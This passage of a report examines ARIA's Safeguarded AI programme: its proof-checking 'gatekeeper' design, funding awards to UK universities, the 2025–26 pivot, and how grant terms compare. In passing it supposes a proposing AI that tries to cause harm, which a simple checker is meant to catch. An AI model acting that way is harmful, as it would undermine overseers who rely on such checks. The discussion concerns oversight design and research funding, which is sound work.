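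Quinn questioned how seriously the companies and the government take the effort, calling £27 million "a rounding error" beside spending on AI development. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, so its gift was worth less than a thousandth of 1% of the company, but AISI would have to replace a fifth of the fund if OpenAI withdrew. This gives AISI a reason to keep its donors happy even if they never ask for anything. Publishing how much each funder gave and which projects it paid for would at least let outsiders check whether company money went to different kinds of research.

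## What did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme ask universities to build?

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme sought the parts of a single system, a "gatekeeper" that would stand between a powerful AI and whatever it controlled, and let through only actions that came with evidence of their safety. The programme was narrower than the Alignment Project, which ARIA also backed and in which AISI asked people in many fields what they could contribute to alignment. ARIA launched Safeguarded AI more than a year before that project opened.

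ARIA argued in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) that existing ways of reducing the risks of AI could not ensure safety on their own. According to its early programme page, it wanted numerical guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Aircraft engineers, for example, show that the chance of a dangerous failure is below a stated limit, rather than proving that a plane will never crash.

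ARIA also hoped that a successful demonstration would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such a gatekeeper, according to its later summary of the original plan. It has since changed that plan, and this section describes the design it took to universities in 2024.

### How the gatekeeper would work

The design had four parts:

1. **A world model.** Experts write a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI will act, including how likely different events are.
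2. **A safety specification.** People state precisely what must not happen, or how small its probability must be.
3. **An AI that proposes actions.** It suggests an action, or a controller, which is a program that chooses actions. With it comes a "proof certificate", an argument that the controller meets the specification in the world model.
4. **A checker.** A separate and much simpler program goes through the certificate. If the argument holds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise it does not.

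Nobody has to trust the AI that makes the proposals, because the checker would reject a false proof even if the AI were mistaken or trying to cause harm. The checker can be simple because checking a proof is often far easier than finding one. According to Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, the approach avoids the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to reveal what it really knows.

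### An example: balancing a small grid

The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA planned to demonstrate the idea in one field by the end of the programme, and that electricity grids were a candidate. Grid operators have to match supply with demand at every moment. They cannot tell exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available. Balancing supply and demand costs Britain's National Grid over £3 billion a year, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*.

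Suppose an AI system decides how much reserve power a small regional grid should hold for the next half-hour. These figures are invented:

1. In the world model, forecasts of demand and wind power are both slightly wrong. The errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, with standard deviations of 30 megawatts (MW) for demand and 40 MW for wind. The standard deviation of the two together is 50 MW, because 30² + 40² = 50².
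2. The specification limits the chance of a shortfall to 1 in 500, or 0.2%.
3. The AI proposes a reserve of 100 MW, which is two standard deviations. The chance of a shortfall is about 2.3%, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the plan.
4. The AI tries again with 150 MW, or three standard deviations. The chance is now about 0.13%, and the checker accepts the plan.

An operator who had been holding 250 MW out of caution could release 100 MW of it.

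The specification has to cover the whole period rather than set a limit for each half-hour. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so a grid that only just met the half-hourly limit would run short about 35 times. The theory call therefore asked for ways to write "specifications about state-trajectories", meaning the sequences of conditions a system passes through. The supermartingale certificates that Mirco Giacobbe works on at Birmingham suit this task because they prove an upper limit on the chance that a system ever enters a dangerous state.

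### When the model is wrong

The main technical objection, which also applies to the theory work that AISI funds, is that a proof covers only the model, and the model may not match the world. On a cold, still evening, people turn up their heating just as the wind drops, so the two forecasting errors are not independent. If they always occurred together, the combined standard deviation would be 70 MW, and a reserve of 150 MW would fall short about 1.6% of the time, eight times the limit. The checker would still accept the plan, because the proof contains no mistake.

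The same problem affects the words in a specification. Shallow Review notes that the approach "does require that we solve ontology", which roughly means making sure the model's terms correspond to real things. This is fairly easy for a grid, where engineers can measure a shortfall in megawatts. It is harder for clinical trials, ARIA's other example, because a drug might cause harm years after the trial, or harm of a kind nobody thought to record.

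ARIA asked its theory teams to represent different sources of uncertainty in their models and to "soundly over approximate" the systems they described. An over-approximation covers everything the real system might do, and usually some things it would never do, so an action that is safe in all those cases is safe in the real one. ARIA recruited specialists in imprecise probability, which uses ranges instead of single figures.

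In the grid example, the modellers could allow the two errors to be anything from independent to perfectly linked. The AI would then have to prove its plan safe in the worst case. The smallest acceptable reserve would rise from about 144 MW to just over 200 MW, still less than the cautious operator's 250 MW.

This works for uncertainties the modellers know about, but not for an event that nobody put in the model, such as an attacker switching off a wind farm. The modellers cannot include everything, because a grid built to survive every conceivable failure would need a reserve that nobody could afford. Someone still has to judge which possibilities belong in the model, and no proof can determine that. An operator could also compare the model's forecasts with events and return to ordinary control when they diverge, if there was time to react.

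The objection is less serious when the system is confined to one field, such as power grids, which engineers can already model well. It is still a serious objection to using gatekeepers for powerful AI in general, because a general-purpose assistant that writes code, gives advice and sends messages acts in a world that nobody knows how to model in enough detail. ARIA has circulated its 2024 thesis with two subtitles, "constructing guaranteed safety" and "constructing safety by design", and the second is easier to defend.

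### The technical areas as first drawn

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas (TAs) and split TA1 into four parts. The budget figures for software and social questions come from Innovate UK Business Connect, and the others come from ARIA.

| Area | What ARIA wanted | Money offered | Projects led by UK universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and proof certificates | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | 13 of 22 |
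| TA1.2 Software | Working programs based on the theory | £14.2 million | Probably one or two, counting TA1.3 |
| TA1.3 Interfaces | Ways for people to use the software | No separate figure | See TA1.2 |
| TA1.4 Social questions | Ways for society to set and govern safety standards | £3.4 million | 2 of 6 |
| TA2 Machine learning | The AI that would help build models, controllers and proofs | £18 million to one non-profit organisation | None; cancelled |
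| TA3 Applications | Uses in fields such as energy, clinical trials and telecoms | No separate figure | 5 of 9 |

TA2 was to have been the largest single award, at almost a third of the programme's budget. ARIA first planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months each to write full proposals. It wanted a winner with strong governance and security because the team would be working with advanced AI.

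In TA2, according to ARIA's 2024 programme page, advanced AI would help experts in each field build their mathematical models. The AI could introduce flaws into a model, and the checker would not catch them because it only checks proofs. The experts would therefore have to understand and approve everything the AI contributed, so it was important that both people and AI systems could use the languages that TA1 was producing.

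### Theory: 22 teams and one definition

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards but chose 22 projects. Researchers at ten British universities led 13 of them, if Strathclyde counts as the lead on the project it shares with Southampton and Heriot-Watt. The rest went to two independent researchers, universities in Italy and Estonia, and small research organisations and companies.

The teams had to define the syntax of the new languages (the rules for writing something down) and their semantics (the exact mathematical meaning of what is written). ARIA wanted a single combined definition, about as long as a dissertation. This is unusual for academics, who normally publish their results separately and don't have to make them fit together.

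The models also had to fit together. One group might model a wind farm, another a battery and a third the cables between them. An engineer who joins these models needs to know that the guarantees for each part still hold for the whole system. Many of the teams therefore used category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. Fabio Zanasi's project at UCL concerns string diagrams, which represent processes as boxes joined by wires. Redrawing a diagram according to fixed rules is a valid way to calculate.

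Other teams are working on particular kinds of model. Alex Kavvos at Bristol is using event structures, which record the order in which events must happen and which events rule each other out. A circuit breaker, for example, cannot reset before it has tripped. Radu Calinescu's team at York is working on a framework for modelling and verifying systems that involve chance. Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Southampton and Heriot-Watt and Robert Atkey of Strathclyde are studying a logic for reasoning about quantities, as a basis for verifying machine learning.

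Judging by their titles, most of the projects are in logic, probability or programming language theory. ARIA was funding safety research in university groups that had little to do with training AI models. The Alignment Project later tried to do something similar with economists and complexity theorists.

ARIA publishes a quarterly register of signed grants and contracts worth more than £25,000. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for July to September 2024 lists nearly all the awards that appear to be for theory, and the *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for the following quarter lists one more, to UCL. These awards total about £5.5 million, of which £3.6 million went to UK universities. The total is more than the £3.5 million in the call, though one Oxford grant runs for two years.

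All but one of the university theory grants lasted 12 months, and most began in August or September 2024. ARIA signed its main software contracts between July and September 2025, when many of those grants were due to end. A theorist on a one-year contract could have left by the time the programmers had questions about the theory.

### Software: where the large sums went

ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September 2025 lists contracts of £4.0 million with Obsidian Systems, £3.2 million with Ink & Switch and £3.0 million with HASH, none of which is a university. The contracts total £10.2 million, nearly as much as all the university awards in the table below combined.

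The only Safeguarded AI award to a university in that quarter was £759,728 to UCL for 21 months. Its timing suggests it was for software or interfaces, but the registers list only the programme, not the technical area. The average of £2.4 million to £4.7 million a team in ARIA's software call is therefore a poor guide to what an academic group could expect.

### Social questions: who sets the limit?

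Somebody has to choose the 1 in 500 limit in the grid example. Mathematicians can prove that a controller meets the limit, but they have no special authority to set it. A hospital might want a much lower risk of a power cut, while a factory that could stop its machines might accept more risk in return for cheaper electricity.

ARIA funded six teams in law, economics, policy and philosophy to work on such questions. At Warwick, Markus Brill is using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The method matters because if a regulator averaged everyone's preferred limit, a group could shift the result by asking for something extreme. Taking the middle answer instead would make such exaggeration much less useful.

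Birmingham's project, by Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe with Yang Zhang at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, is on verifying safety while preserving privacy. A company may not want to show a regulator how its AI system works. In principle, cryptography could let the company prove that the system meets a safety standard without revealing those details.

All six organisations have an award in the registers that fits this part of the programme. The awards total about £3.1 million, close to the £3.4 million offered, which suggests that the matches are correct. Warwick received £1,150,801 for a project on how people should agree on what to prove mathematically. This was the largest single award to a British university under Safeguarded AI before later increases. It would pay for about seven postdoctoral researchers for the 16 months, at a full cost of £120,000 a year each.

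### Applications: groundwork for a system that did not exist

Nine teams worked on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. ARIA signed their agreements before it had chosen anyone to build the machine learning for the gatekeeper, so the teams' job was to do the preparatory work.

One of Oxford's projects addresses a harder version of the grid problem. Over the next decade, Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid. Together they could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but there are too many for one central computer to direct. *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project's web page, proposes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error how to coordinate. Companies have held back from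 using it because it has no safety guarantee. Without one, a million cars could all respond to a low price by starting to charge at 7 kilowatts each, suddenly raising demand by 7 gigawatts.

ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for January to March 2025 lists eight awards that fit this part of the programme, and HASH received a ninth in December 2024. The nine awards total £4.8 million. Five went to universities, two of them to Oxford and one each to Birmingham, Exeter and York. These five were worth £2.9 million, or 59% of the total.

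The five university awards were grants, while the four companies received contracts. Every other Safeguarded AI award to a British university was also a grant.

### The seed grants

ARIA also awards smaller seed grants outside its main programmes, to back ideas that do not fit a programme director's plan. These grants fall under "opportunity spaces", ARIA's term for the broad areas in which it works. Safeguarded AI belongs to the Mathematics for Safe AI space, for which ARIA planned seed grants of up to £500,000 each and £5 million in total.

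ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for April to June 2025 lists three such grants to British universities, all close to the maximum: £478,404 to Glasgow, £496,798 to Manchester and £499,642 to Oxford. Oxford received another, for £87,889, that August.

By June 2026 the registers listed 14 seed awards worth £4.6 million. About a third of the money, £1.6 million, went to the four grants to British universities. The other recipients included Redwood Research, an American non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

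### What each university received

The table covers awards that ARIA signed with UK universities between July 2024 and September 2025. The registers do not name the projects, so the last column is inferred from dates, amounts and ARIA's lists of teams. Two identical Oxford entries for £89,484, signed on the same day, are counted as one because Oxford leads three theory projects and this leaves three grants to match.

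| University | Signed | Amount | Months | Legal type | Probable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Sept 2024 | £243,317 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| Oxford | Sept 2024 | £89,484 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| Oxford | Sept 2024 | £682,304 | 24 | Grant | Theory |
| Oxford | Feb 2025 | £769,154 | 15 | Grant | Applications |
| Oxford | Feb 2025 | £499,999 | 15 | Grant | Applications |
| Oxford | June 2025 | £499,642 | 12 | Grant | Seed |
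| Oxford | Aug 2025 | £87,889 | 18 | Grant | Seed |
| Birmingham | Sept 2024 | £596,349 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| Birmingham | Feb 2025 | £623,522 | 15 | Grant | Applications |
| Birmingham | Mar 2025 | £583,279 | 17 | Grant | Social questions |
| UCL | Sept 2024 | £288,733 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| UCL | Nov 2024 | £259,273 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| UCL | July 2025 | £759,728 | 21 | Grant | Software or interfaces |
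| Warwick | May 2025 | £1,150,801 | 16 | Grant | Social questions |
| York | Aug 2024 | £306,617 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| York | Jan 2025 | £460,329 | 15 | Grant | Applications |
| Manchester | Aug 2024 | £97,228 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| Manchester | June 2025 | £496,798 | 18 | Grant | Seed |
| Edinburgh | Sept 2024 | £225,169 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| Edinburgh | June 2025 | £283,061 | 36 | Grant | Unclear |
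| Exeter | Jan 2025 | £504,257 | 15 | Grant | Applications |
| Glasgow | June 2025 | £478,404 | 24 | Grant | Seed |
| Strathclyde | Sept 2024 | £257,391 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| Sussex | Sept 2024 | £230,434 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| Kent | Sept 2024 | £225,508 | 12 | Grant | Theory |
| Bristol | Aug 2024 | £136,977 | 12 | Grant | Theory |

The 26 awards went to 13 universities:

| University | Safeguarded AI | Seed grants | Total |
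|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | £2,284,258 | £587,531 | £2,871,789 |
| Birmingham | £1,803,150 | – | £1,803,150 |
| UCL | £1,307,734 | – | £1,307,734 |
| Warwick | £1,150,801 | – | £1,150,801 |
| York | £766,946 | – | £766,946 |
| Manchester | £97,228 | £496,798 | £594,026 |
| Edinburgh | £508,230 | – | £508,230 |
| Exeter | £504,257 | – | £504,257 |
| Glasgow | – | £478,404 | £478,404 |
| Strathclyde | £257,391 | – | £257,391 |
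| Sussex | £230,434 | – | £230,434 |
| Kent | £225,508 | – | £225,508 |
| Bristol | £136,977 | – | £136,977 |
| **All** | **£9,272,914** | **£1,562,733** | **£10,835,647** |

The median award was £383,473, nearly twice the maximum for AISI's small grants but less than the Alignment Project's rough average of £450,000. Without the seed grants, the median was £297,675. The median was £243,317 for theory and £504,257 for applications.

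Oxford and Birmingham together received 43% of the money. Their lead has since grown, because ARIA raised Birmingham's £623,522 grant to £1,509,790 in May 2026 and extended it by 19 months. These changes, listed in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for April to June, take Birmingham's total to about £2.7 million.

These totals are probably too low for some universities. They exclude anything ARIA signed between October and December 2025 or after June 2026. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March lists no new Safeguarded AI awards to universities. The April to June register shows that ARIA increased a UCL grant to £2,175,237 but does not name the programme. The grant's original sum matches none of UCL's awards in the table. If the grant is for Safeguarded AI, UCL's total is about £3.5 million, more than Oxford's.

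The totals may be too high for universities that share their awards. Strathclyde has a £257,391 grant that appears to be for the quantitative logic project, while Southampton and Heriot-Watt have no Safeguarded AI awards in these registers. Strathclyde may be passing part of that grant to them.

These sums are also awards, not spending. ARIA signed Birmingham's theory grant, worth £596,349 over 12 months, on 2 September 2024. The first payment to the university in the registers is £73,454 on 4 March 2025, halfway through the project. By then ARIA had paid about 12% of the award, not counting any payments below the £25,000 threshold.

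The universities won £9.3 million under Safeguarded AI itself, about 16% of the programme's £59 million budget. ARIA never meant most of the money for academic groups. It had planned to spend over £32 million on the software and machine learning calls, for which it wanted organisations that could build and run large systems.

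## Why did ARIA change the programme, and what happened to the university teams?

Between autumn 2025 and May 2026, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine learning award, dropped the second phase of its applications work, changed the programme's director and rewrote its thesis. It promised to honour the grants it had already signed, but most university teams lost the chance of a next stage.

### The £18 million award

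ARIA opened the final competition for the award on 25 June 2025. The winner would have spent 2026 and 2027 building the AI that was to propose actions and prove them safe.

Universities could not host the work, because ARIA did not expect them to have strong enough governance or security. A university could still help set up a separate non-profit with its own board, and ARIA gave the Alan Turing Institute and the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, as examples. Applicants had up to 40 pages to describe the organisation and only 10 for the research. They had 14 weeks to apply and secure conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, which would have been hard for academics who did not already have a backer.

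ARIA called off the competition at about the time applications closed, on 1 October. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, David Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. He expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help. The chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA therefore didn't have to review the proposals, but the applicants had presumably done most of the writing by then.

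### Does ARIA's explanation hold up?

Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same pattern. There is more direct evidence in a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites in a later call, in which Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs of correctness. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for writing verified software. Results like these gave ARIA less reason to pay for a specialist team.

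ARIA's explanation accounts for its decision to cancel the competition better than it accounts for the timing. In the June call, ARIA had already asked applicants to predict how general progress in AI would affect their results, "assuming no slowdown", and how they would use AI to speed up their own research. It therefore expected rapid progress three months before the cancellation, and must have concluded that even that forecast was too cautious.

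The evidence is also stronger for software than for the power grids and clinical trials in the original plan. The benchmark supplied the specifications, but the original plan also relied on AI to help write the world models, which is a different skill.

ARIA gave up on persuading the world to keep powerful AI behind a gatekeeper because, according to its new thesis, timely international agreement had become less likely. Faster progress does not explain this part of the change and, if anything, makes a gatekeeper more urgent. On its programme page, ARIA also said events had disproved the idea that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. If anyone can use such a model, it matters less that one British organisation keeps its own behind a checker. This is a judgement about companies and governments, so measurements of what models can do cannot settle it.

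### The thesis of May 2026

Nora Ammann took over as director between the November interview and the new thesis, and Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser. Ammann had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began and took part in the conversation that ended the £18 million competition, so the handover does not explain the change of direction.

The new thesis has two technical areas. TA1, now called Tooling, received the £18 million. Applications changed from TA3 to TA2, so "TA2" refers to different areas before and after the change.

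TA1 is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software, or models of physical systems, together with proofs that the results meet a specification. To design a firewall for a water company, for example, people would first state which connections it may allow. AI agents would then try many designs and proofs in parallel, each working on its own copy of the project. A small checker rejects invalid proofs, and the shared database accepts a theorem only with a valid one. The original statement can still contain mistakes, such as failing to exclude a former contractor's laptop, so ARIA is also funding tools that show people hidden assumptions and awkward cases in what they have asked for.

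Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. A decade ago HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed that verified software could withstand determined attackers, even on a helicopter with a crew. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive, but Dalrymple proposed the firewall before she took up the post.

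The obstacle has been the labour required. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. That is fewer than two lines per person per working day. If AI can do most of the proving, the same method could cover far larger programs.

Formal proof also suits cybersecurity better than power grids, because a program's possible behaviour is easier to describe completely than the weather. But ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from flaws that proof could remove. The rest involves methods such as tricking staff or tampering with a supplier's products.

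Cancelling the £18 million award also left the toolkit without a long-term maintainer. The new organisation was due to take over its maintenance in August or September 2027. ARIA now lists maintenance after the programme ends in December 2027 among its unanswered questions.

### Which university teams carried on?

ARIA promised that the handover would not change TA1 teams' contracts, funding or objectives. The promise came too late for most university theorists, because all but one of their grants were due to end by November 2025, before Ammann took over. ARIA may have extended some of these grants late in 2025, but by May 2026 it described TA1 as fully funded, so theory groups had no new money to compete for.

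ARIA's payments don't show which teams were still working. ARIA paid Kent £165,782 in April 2026, about seven months after the university's theory grant was due to end, but that could have been for a late invoice or for something else.

ARIA cancelled the second phase of the applications work but let all the existing pilots finish. It said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made "exceptional progress". The table shows the five university pilots, with end dates counted from the month of signing.

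| University | Original award | Due to end | Change listed in ARIA's register, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | £623,522 | May 2026 | Raised to £1,509,790, with 19 more months |
| Oxford | £769,154 | May 2026 | None |
| Oxford | £499,999 | May 2026 | None |
| Exeter | £504,257 | April 2026 | None |
| York | £460,329 | April 2026 | None |

Birmingham's extension should last until the end of the programme. The other four teams appear to have stopped on schedule, though the register shows only increases of more than half the original value, so smaller extensions would not appear in it. ARIA could also have agreed extensions after June.

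Most of these teams would not have continued under the old plan either. ARIA had intended to cut its nine pilots to between two and four fields in July 2026 and pay for a finished product in each. The cancellation ended the teams' chance to compete for that funding.

Companies gained more from the change than universities did. HASH, the start-up behind a pilot on pharmaceutical supply chains, received an extra £5.7 million, more than six times Birmingham's increase. The increased contract was originally worth about £818,000, which matches an applications pilot rather than HASH's £3.0 million software contract. The team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and was working with companies to test its ideas. Ink & Switch, which builds software for TA1, received another £1.7 million. About 11% of the £8.3 million in increases that can be matched to Safeguarded AI went to a British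 university. The share is about 22% if UCL's £1.2 million increase also belongs to the programme.

### The cybersecurity call

The new TA2 opened with a £20 million call on 20 May 2026. The call offered about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each of three to six "blue teams", which build security software and prove that it works as specified. One "red team" would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack what they built.

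Projects run in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving it correct, and the red team attacks it for a week. The blue team uses the last week to study the results and choose its next target, which ARIA must approve. One suggested target is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers. A team would start with the part of the SSH software that handles messages from users who haven't logged in, where one bug can give an attacker control of the machine, and might eventually replace the whole program.

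Universities can apply, and they employ many formal verification specialists, but the call suits few academic groups. ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on 31 July and start work on 1 September, which is too soon for a university to advertise and fill a post. The targets change every eight weeks, which makes them a poor basis for a PhD. ARIA also ruled out research prototypes with no route to real use.

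The budget supports the same conclusion. ARIA expected teams of two to four people and up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. Four postdoctoral researchers at £120,000 a year each would cost £600,000 over 15 months, and seven cycles of computing would cost at most £1.4 million. The total of at most £2 million is well below the smallest award, so ARIA seems to have expected teams to pay more than university salaries. An academic group is more likely to do well as the proof specialist in a company's bid than by leading its own.

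ARIA says it is funding eight cybersecurity projects, one more than the maximum of seven teams in its call, but that total does not show how many are university projects. An equal split of the £20 million would give each project £2.5 million. In early December, another ARIA page still said the successful teams would be announced "in the coming months", probably because nobody had updated it.

The call has since become rolling. Innovate UK Business Connect listed a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the autumn round, with decisions due by 30 November. The original call ends in November 2027, so a team that starts in January would have at most 11 months unless ARIA extends the timetable. So short a period would be even harder for a university that needs to recruit.

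### Scaling Trust

ARIA's other new source of money is better suited to academics. Scaling Trust, a separate £49.8 million programme directed by the entrepreneur Alex Obadia, is about how AI agents can deal safely with agents they have no reason to trust. For example, if two people use agents to negotiate the sale of a car, the seller's agent must not reveal the lowest price its owner would accept, and the buyer's agent needs proof that the car exists and belongs to the seller. ARIA wants agents that can work out and check the security arrangements for such a deal themselves.

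ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides the programme into an "Arena", where agents compete for prizes from an initial pool of £8 million, a track for open-source tools, and a fundamental research track. The research track has four subjects:

- Formal AI security aims to define attacks by AI agents precisely enough to prove which defences work against them.
- Cyber-physical primitives are ways of establishing facts about the physical world, such as whether a sensor reading is authentic.
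- Generative security is about agents that design and verify their own cryptographic protocols.
- "Bluesky" research is open to ideas that fit none of the other subjects.

ARIA planned three research centres, one for each of the first three subjects, with about £2 million to £3 million each. A new centre at a university could qualify, whereas universities could not host the cancelled £18 million award. Four to 12 smaller teams would each receive £100,000 to £300,000, about the size of the old theory grants. On these figures, the research track would cost £6.4 million to £12.6 million, or 13% to 25% of the programme.

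ARIA also said it would avoid imposing short-term metrics on these researchers and would agree milestones with each project, which gives theorists far more freedom than an eight-week cycle. But projects last six to 18 months, which is short for centres that ARIA wants to become long-term homes for their subjects. A university would have to appoint staff and attract students before learning, in mid-2027, whether ARIA would pay for more. The subject has also changed, so many of the logicians and category theorists from Safeguarded AI would need a new research question, though a cryptographer could apply with existing work.

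The first awards came later than planned. ARIA had told winners to sign by 12 June 2026 or risk losing their offers, but the register to the end of June lists no research awards for the programme, only £27,800 for an events company. By November, ARIA's website showed the first funded projects. ARIA says it had also funded short discovery projects before the main call, including one by Martin Kleppmann at Cambridge on cryptographic checks for supply chain data. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* names Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design as the partners building the Arena, none of them a university. The Arena should open in early 2027, after ARIA missed its original target of late 2026.

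ARIA now accepts both research and tooling proposals on a rolling basis and reviews them quarterly, though it may make no awards in a given quarter. In its April to June register, ARIA forecast a £10 million rolling call across Scaling Trust and Safeguarded AI, with 48-month agreements from December 2026. These would be the first awards in either programme long enough to cover a full PhD. However, ARIA does not treat its forecasts as commitments, and the published Scaling Trust call still limits research projects to 18 months.

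## How do ARIA's terms differ from those of a research council grant?

A university with a research council grant can run the project largely as it sees fit. With an ARIA grant, it needs permission to change the work, and ARIA reviews its progress every quarter. The government keeps even more control over the Alignment Project grants it pays for directly. All three funders can stop funding a project even if the university has done nothing wrong.

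ARIA has two grant templates. The *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) covers most kinds of research, and the *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024) covers work with no intended application. UKRI has one set of terms for its seven research councils. AISI's closest equivalent is DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, an example agreement for the Alignment Project awards that DSIT paid for while it was AISI's parent ministry.

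Signed agreements can differ from these templates. ARIA's letter leaves a space for agreed amendments, and DSIT's example contains a margin note in which an official asks whether to change a clause. ARIA's templates date from 30 October 2024, but most Safeguarded AI theory teams signed in August or September 2024, so they may have had an earlier version.

### Grants and contracts at ARIA

ARIA steers its projects closely, but its registers list its university awards as grants rather than contracts. In the register for April to June 2025, universities in Safeguarded AI received grants, while companies and non-profits received contracts. All 26 awards that ARIA signed with universities between July 2024 and September 2025 were grants, whether for £87,889 or £1.15 million.

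Subsidy law probably explains the split. ARIA makes its standard grants on the basis that the project is not an economic activity. University research usually meets that condition, but a company developing a product would find it hard to show that it does. ARIA's *Research Contract Agreement* (2024) has no subsidy clause, presumably because ARIA is buying research rather than giving financial help.

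| | Grant | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To support the project described in the application | To do research "at the direction of and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes" |
| Changes ARIA asks for | The university cannot unreasonably refuse | The same, but ARIA must give 30 days' notice and its reasons |
| Payment | Claims for money already spent | Invoices for agreed outputs |
| ARIA's rights to the results | It can use reports internally to shape its programmes | It has a permanent, free licence for non-commercial use in its programmes |
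| Price to government customers | No higher than other customers pay | Discounted until the discounts reach twice the value of the contract |
| Legal claims by outsiders | No duty to cover ARIA's losses | The contractor must cover most of ARIA's losses |

A company with a £3 million contract could owe the government £6 million in discounts on products that use the research. A university with a grant would not owe these discounts and would avoid much of the legal risk.

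But an ARIA grant gives the university no more freedom over the research itself than an ARIA contract does. In either case, ARIA can raise or cut the funding, redefine the outputs, require remedial work or end the agreement after each review. A grant holder isn't entitled to the 30 days' notice of changes that a contractor gets.

### Choosing and starting a project

Suppose a lecturer wants to hire a postdoctoral researcher for 18 months to study how reliably a weak AI model can catch a stronger model's mistakes. At a full cost of £120,000 a year, the post comes to £180,000.

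A researcher can submit a proposal to EPSRC at any time. Peers review it, and a panel ranks it. If she gets the grant, UKRI expects her to review other people's proposals in return.

At ARIA, she needs a programme director whose plans cover the subject. Scaling Trust is the most likely programme, since its research track includes formal AI security and funds projects of this length and cost. The programme team would judge the proposal by how much it helps the programme. An excellent proposal could fail because another team is already doing similar work, or because the director no longer needs the work.

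AISI has no scheme open to her. In the Alignment Project's first round, AISI staff and outside experts would both have had a say in the decision.

ARIA and AISI both aim to move quickly. AISI planned about four months from opening the Alignment Project to the start of work, and ARIA planned 15 weeks for its cybersecurity call. UKRI's grant terms set no limit on how long a decision can take, but they give the university more time after the decision.

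| | Research council grant | ARIA grant | Alignment Project grant paid by DSIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed to start after the agreed date | 6 months | 30 days | 3 months |
| Who can change the research | The university, after consulting UKRI on major changes | The university with ARIA's written consent; ARIA by request | DSIT, on reasonable written notice |
| Scheduled reviews | None | Quarterly | Monthly |
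| Payment | To a schedule, checked against spending at the end | Monthly or quarterly, in arrears | Monthly, in arrears |
| Notice before publishing a paper | None | 30 days where practicable, and at least 48 hours | None |
| Notice to end the grant without fault | "Reasonable notice" | 60 days | 30 working days |

The time allowed to start matters because the lecturer has to recruit. With an ARIA grant, she should agree a start date several months away or have someone ready to begin, because ARIA can extend the 30 days allowed for starting but doesn't have to.

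UKRI now allows shorter extensions for recruitment delays. An earlier version of its guidance, *fEC Grants Standard Terms and Conditions of Grant Guidance*, allowed up to 12 months for delays in appointing staff. Under the current rules, a university can extend a grant by no more than six months in total for recruitment and most other delays, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The new limit also applies to existing grants, because UKRI can change its terms at any time, so a lecturer who won a grant under the old rules may have less time than she planned for.

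### Reporting and payment

Over 18 months, the lecturer would have six reviews with ARIA or 18 with AISI. For ARIA, she would rate the project's technical progress and its delivery as red, amber or green each quarter, report on milestones and account for spending. ARIA staff can also visit to discuss results and look for inventions worth protecting.

Research councils don't routinely review projects, though they can ask for an update or visit the team. The lecturer would mainly record papers and other results in an online system, during the project and for some years afterwards.

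Frequent reviews take time, but they can also help. A postdoctoral researcher who gets stuck in the third month of an ARIA project will soon discuss the problem with someone who knows what other teams in the programme are doing, whereas a research council might not hear about it until the project was over.

ARIA and DSIT also pay after the university has spent the money. The post costs £10,000 a month. If ARIA pays quarterly and takes the full 30 days allowed after approving a claim, the university will have spent over £40,000 before the first payment arrives. On DSIT's monthly schedule, it will have spent about £25,000.

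### Changing the research

Suppose the researchers find after five months that their question was badly framed. The stronger model rarely makes the kind of mistake they set out to study, but it often makes another kind.

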